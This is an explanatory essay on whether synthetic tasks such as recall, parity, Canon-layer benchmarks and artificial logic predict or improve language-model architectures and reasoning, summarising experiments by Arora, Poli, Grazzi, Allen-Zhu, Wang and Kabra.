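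Arora and colleagues measured the gap in perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. To test whether recall caused the gap, they took a simple convolutional model with about 350 million parameters and added attention to three layers, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. Perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the 9.44 of a transformer of similar size. When they applied attention at random tokens instead, perplexity rose to 12.94.

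Yet an earlier version of the same synthetic task, though it tested the right skill, was too easy to reveal the difference between attention and gated convolutions. It had one query per list, always in the same place, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Gated convolutions solved it perfectly, which suggested that they could match attention. Arora and colleagues noticed the problem only because they examined errors on real text. They then built a harder version with many queries at varying positions and 8,192 possible tokens. On lists of up to 512 tokens, attention solved it using vectors of 64 numbers, while the convolutional designs needed vectors with at least as many numbers as the list had tokens.

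### Ranking designs with a set of small tests

Because a single test can miss a weakness, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) put together six tests in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*. Three test recall, first in its plain form, then with irrelevant tokens mixed in, and then with keys and values that are several tokens long. In the other three, the network copies selected tokens in order, compresses a sequence into a single vector, or memorises a fixed table of pairs. Training a network on each test takes minutes.

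Researchers tested tiny versions of 21 designs on synthetic tasks, then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Designs that alternate different kinds of layer scored 8.1% higher on the synthetic tasks than designs with only one kind. They also predicted text better, and the best new designs had up to 20% lower perplexity than existing ones for the same training compute.

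These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear that the small tests can *rank* designs. Test scores tracked perplexity most closely among versions of one design, Hyena, with up to four successive improvements. Poli and colleagues found more noise when they compared different families of designs, the comparison a developer most needs. Scores on the memorisation test did not predict perplexity, probably because all the designs did about equally well on it. Earlier research had already shown that adding some attention to a convolutional model helps with language, so researchers had reason to expect mixtures to succeed.

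The ranking on real text also changed with the kind of input. When Poli and colleagues fed the models single bytes (roughly characters) instead of the usual tokens, the transformer did worse than the alternatives, including some without any attention. One set of test scores cannot match both rankings, so a developer would have to adapt the tests to the kind of input the model will receive.

### Does it help a language model to solve parity?

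Recurrent networks avoid the cost of attention by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it with each token. In the simplest linear version, the state is a single number h. Each token multiplies it by a factor a and adds a number b:

new h = a × h + b

This is enough to compute parity. A 0 leaves h unchanged (a = 1, b = 0), and a 1 turns h into 1 − h (a = −1, b = 1). Starting from h = 0, the string 1011 gives the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1.

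The method needs a negative factor, but popular designs such as Mamba and DeltaNet allowed only factors between 0 and 1. With such a factor, h settles down or keeps growing over a long run of ones, when it should alternate. In a state made of many numbers, the eigenvalues of a matrix play the role of a. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved that no linear recurrent network with finite precision and factors limited to between 0 and 1 can compute parity for strings of every length. They then allowed factors from −1 to 1, which requires no extra computation.

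The change raised Mamba's best score on parity from 0.00 to 1.00 and DeltaNet's from 0.02 to 1.00, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The networks had trained on strings of at most 40 bits, and the test strings had up to 256.

The change had a small and inconsistent effect on language modeling. Grazzi and colleagues trained language models with and without it on 100 billion tokens. With the change, the average score on standard benchmarks rose from 47.3% to 48.2% for a Mamba model with 370 million parameters, but fell from 53.1% to 52.4% for a DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion. DeltaNet also predicted code and mathematics better, while Mamba predicted them worse. The researchers had expected the change to help with such text because a model often has to keep track of changing values in it.

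A successor, *DeltaProduct* (2025), updates the state several times per token. Even with negative factors, five layers of DeltaNet could not learn to track five cups when each step may rearrange all of them, although one layer is enough when each step only swaps two. With four updates per token, a single layer can learn the harder version. Language models with this design also performed much better on texts longer than those in training. But their perplexity was only modestly better than that of DeltaNet models with the same number of parameters, and the computation in the recurrent layers grows in proportion to the number of updates.

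The largest model with negative factors gives more encouraging results. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, with an improved form of DeltaNet that allows negative factors. The new model matched Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens.

The saving is large, but it comes from comparing a hybrid with a transformer, so it does not show how much the negative factors contributed. Merrill and colleagues mention that three other hybrids, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, do not use them. The benefits also appeared in unexpected places. In theory, the hybrid should be better at following a program's execution, yet after the main stage of training it scored 17.1% on code, compared with 19.6% for Olmo 3, and it moved slightly ahead only after a further stage. Merrill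 and colleagues acknowledge that the link between solving formal problems and doing better on MMLU is not obvious. They propose that a network able to express more kinds of computation learns more efficiently in general.

### Five deeper tasks and a new layer

Allen-Zhu rejected recall and copying tasks as too shallow for comparing designs and built five harder ones that the network has to solve without writing out its reasoning.

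| Task | What the network has to do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follow up to 16 links in a scrambled chain | Depth of reasoning |
| Brevo | List everything an item depends on, directly or indirectly, in a valid order | Breadth of reasoning |
| Capo | Remember invented biographies after seeing each one 100 times | Capacity for knowledge |
| Mano | Work out nested arithmetic modulo 23 | Use of stored knowledge |
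| Lano | Write sequences that obey an artificial grammar | Grasp of structure |

These tasks led to a new component, the Canon layer, named after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody one after another. It adds to each position's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

new hₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Each w is a learned list of weights, one for every entry in the vector. A Canon layer helps with sequences such as "A 4 ... A ?", where the model has to recall the 4. The first A has no access to the 4 that follows it, so a transformer normally needs one attention layer to copy A into the position of the 4 and another to find that position from the second A. A Canon layer can do the first step by passing information between neighbours, without searching the whole text.

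Canon layers add less than half a percent to the parameters of a small transformer, but they let it follow two to four times as many hops on the synthetic tasks. Saving one attention layer cannot explain a gain this large, and putting Canon only in the first layer produced little of it. Allen-Zhu attributes the rest to faster learning, because training signals can reach earlier tokens more directly. The ordinary transformer might catch up with unlimited training.

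Adding Canon layers also changed the ranking of designs. Gated linear attention (GLA), a simple recurrent design, had been the weakest, and Mamba2 had looked clearly better. But Mamba2 already contains a small convolution that does part of what Canon does. Without that convolution, Mamba2 fell to the level of GLA, and GLA with Canon matched or beat Mamba2. Much of Mamba2's apparent advantage therefore came from the convolution rather than its main idea.

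#### How the gains held in real pretraining

Allen-Zhu then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, and several of the synthetic results held. Adding Canon made GLA perform as well as the best recurrent designs. Removing Mamba2's convolution reduced it to the level of GLA without Canon, as it had on the synthetic tasks. Canon also made transformers with no encoding of word position, which normally perform poorly, match standard transformers.

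The most striking synthetic result did not show up. A standard transformer did about equally well with and without Canon. One reason may be that none of the models could do even two hops. In the test, the prompt gave three people's birth years and stated that three others were born in the same years as the first three. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, the models were right 30 to 36% of the time, about the same as guessing among the three years. The experiment therefore cannot show whether Canon helps with eight hops.

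Allen-Zhu reports that the advantage over a standard transformer becomes clear in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, but describes these results as preliminary. They matter more than the smaller runs, where it is too easy to count agreement with the synthetic results as confirmation and dismiss disagreement as noise. For example, removing the convolution from another recurrent design, Gated DeltaNet, ruined its performance on Mano and Lano but made hardly any difference in real pretraining. Allen-Zhu takes this as a sign that pretraining at the smaller scale is too crude a test, but it could equally mean that Mano and Lano exaggerate the importance of the convolution.

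#### Are recall tasks too shallow?

The first recall test supports Allen-Zhu's objection, since designs that performed differently on real text all got perfect scores on it. But the evidence from language models favours the harder version of the test. Recall explained most of a performance gap that developers cared about, and improving a model's recall closed almost all of it.

Allen-Zhu's experiments also show the value of testing recall. In the real pretraining runs, one-hop lookup distinguished transformers from recurrent designs even in texts of a few hundred tokens, while the two-hop test did not distinguish any of the designs. On Depo, recurrent designs managed far fewer hops than transformers, which Allen-Zhu traces to small errors in storing and retrieving facts that multiply with each hop. A recall test with long lists and many queries would detect the same weakness with less compute.

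Recall is therefore a sensible first test for a developer considering a more efficient replacement for attention. It helps little in choosing between two designs that both recall almost perfectly, such as a transformer with Canon layers and one without. Deeper tasks like Depo can reveal differences between such designs, but there is less evidence that their results hold in large models.

### Training on artificial logic

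The second bet is that training on synthetic tasks improves reasoning on natural ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* with ScaleLogic, a generator of logic problems. Each problem lists facts and rules about people, with invented words for their properties, and offers four statements, only one of which follows. With real words in place of the invented ones, a short problem might include "Alice has fur", "Alice is a vertebrate" and "If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", with "Alice is a mammal" as the correct choice.

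The generator works backwards from each of the four statements, adding the premises needed to prove it, then the premises needed to prove those, until the proof has the required depth. It then breaks three of the four proofs by removing or reversing one fact or rule. The wrong statements look as well supported as the right one, so the model has to trace the proofs to tell them apart.

Wang and colleagues varied the depth of the proofs and the expressiveness of the logic, meaning the kinds of rule it allows. The simplest of five levels has only "if-then" rules, and the others add "and", "not", "or" and finally rules that apply to everyone. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote out its reasoning and earned a reward only if its final answer was correct.

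Before training, the model averaged 49.39% on eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and science. After 414 training steps on the richest logic, it averaged 60.05%, though the training problems contained no mathematics or facts about the world. With the two simplest logics, the average levelled off at about 52%.

Richer logic also takes longer to learn, so part of its advantage could come from extra training. Wang and colleagues therefore made two comparisons.

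| What they held equal | Gain with "if-then" only | Gain with the richest logic |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the proofs (about 12 steps) | +0.49 points | +8.10 points |
| Amount of training (about 100 steps) | +2.32 points | +6.33 points |

The second comparison is fairer because, in the first, models trained to the same depth had very different amounts of training. The richest logic still leads by four points in the second. A developer who generated only chains of "if-then" rules might have wrongly concluded that synthetic logic is barely worth using.

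The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of proof depth, with an exponent of 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth took about twice as much training for the simplest logic and six times as much for the richest. Starting with short proofs and gradually lengthening them reduced the amount of training needed.

The models could handle proofs somewhat deeper than those they had trained on. Accuracy fell to chance, which is 25% with four choices, at about three times the training depth, or about 42 steps for a model trained on proofs of up to 14. The small letter networks had a much narrower margin and failed on strings just one letter longer than usual. Either the models had not learned a fully general procedure, or they made occasional mistakes that ruined long proofs.

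### Invented people and real questions

In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (March 2026), Kabra, Yin and colleagues used synthetic tasks closer to their target. One set of training questions is about small worlds of 25 invented people, each described in a short article. A typical question is "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" The prompt includes all the articles, so the task tests whether the model can connect facts it has just read, unlike the earlier tests of chaining facts from memory.

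Reinforcement learning on synthetic data improved all four models tested, which had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on five sets of multi-hop questions, most of them about real people and places. The scores of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, rose by 56 to 131% from their starting values. The people in the training data don't exist, so the model cannot have learned useful facts about them. Its written reasoning also contained more of the correct intermediate answers as training went on.

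The same experiments produced several less favourable results, one of which concerns the training method. Kabra and colleagues trained two models on artificial word problems, either by reinforcement learning or by having them imitate correct worked solutions, then tested them on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia.

| Model and training | Artificial word problems | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
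| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 2% | 36% |
| Imitation | 77% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 65% | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 14% | 59% |
| Imitation | 77% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning | 85% | 67% |

"Untrained" means without this extra training, and HotpotQA scores give partial credit for overlapping words. The smaller model solved the word problems better after imitation than after reinforcement learning, but it improved less on HotpotQA. Success on a synthetic task is therefore not enough to predict transfer. Wang and colleagues also found that imitation did not reproduce their benchmark gains.

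Some of the improvement also has nothing to do with reasoning. Kabra and colleagues trained the models with a reward only for putting the answer between the required markers. This raised an older model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 2% to 43% on HotpotQA, so a large part of its gain came from learning the format. They conclude that format explains none of the gain in the Qwen3 models, which already used the markers. This is convincing for the smallest model, which the format reward raised only from 36% to 38%. The conclusion is less convincing for Qwen3-1.7B, which rose from 59% to 64% with the format reward and to 67% with full training on word problems. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the format reward may account for more than half of that model's gain or for very little.

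Real questions of the same kind were still better training data than synthetic ones. Synthetic data is useful because it costs almost nothing and can be generated without limit.

### Why better scores don't reveal the algorithm

In Kabra and colleagues' experiments, training on word problems, family trees, and puzzles about liars and truth-tellers all improved performance on questions about Wikipedia articles. Adding up quantities and working out who is lying involve different procedures, and neither procedure would answer a question such as which district a Japanese electronics shop comes from. The models must have learned something more general from all of these tasks, so the gains don't show that natural problems require the algorithm a synthetic task teaches.

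One habit that might transfer is writing down an intermediate answer before moving on. If a model learns from the invented worlds to name the birdwatcher first, then the friend, then the nephew, the same habit would help it with a question about a film director's birthplace. In the invented world, it can find each fact by matching a fixed sentence pattern, whereas in a Wikipedia article it may have to interpret a long sentence and ignore a misleading one. The written steps would look alike even if the network produced them in quite different ways in the two settings.

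Training may also bring out an ability that the model already had. Qwen3-4B can reason at length before it answers or respond more briefly. Wang and colleagues started with the brief mode, and during training the model began to write long chains of thought. Some of its gain in mathematics could come from the longer reasoning, and richer logic might produce larger gains because it encourages the model to write more. Rewards unrelated to correctness did not produce the gains, but this explanation is still possible, since only rewards for correct answers would teach a model to reason at length. Comparing the trained model with the original in its longer mode, at equal length, would help show whether training added a new skill or brought back an existing one.

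To show that a model uses the same algorithm on both kinds of problem, researchers would have to look inside it. They could find the attention heads and neurons that the trained model relies on for the invented family trees, switch them off, and check whether the improvement on Wikipedia questions disappears while other abilities remain. Even this would show only that the two tasks share some components. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, uses the same neurons for sums and for questions about months, but the month questions require a further step to convert a sum of 14 into February.
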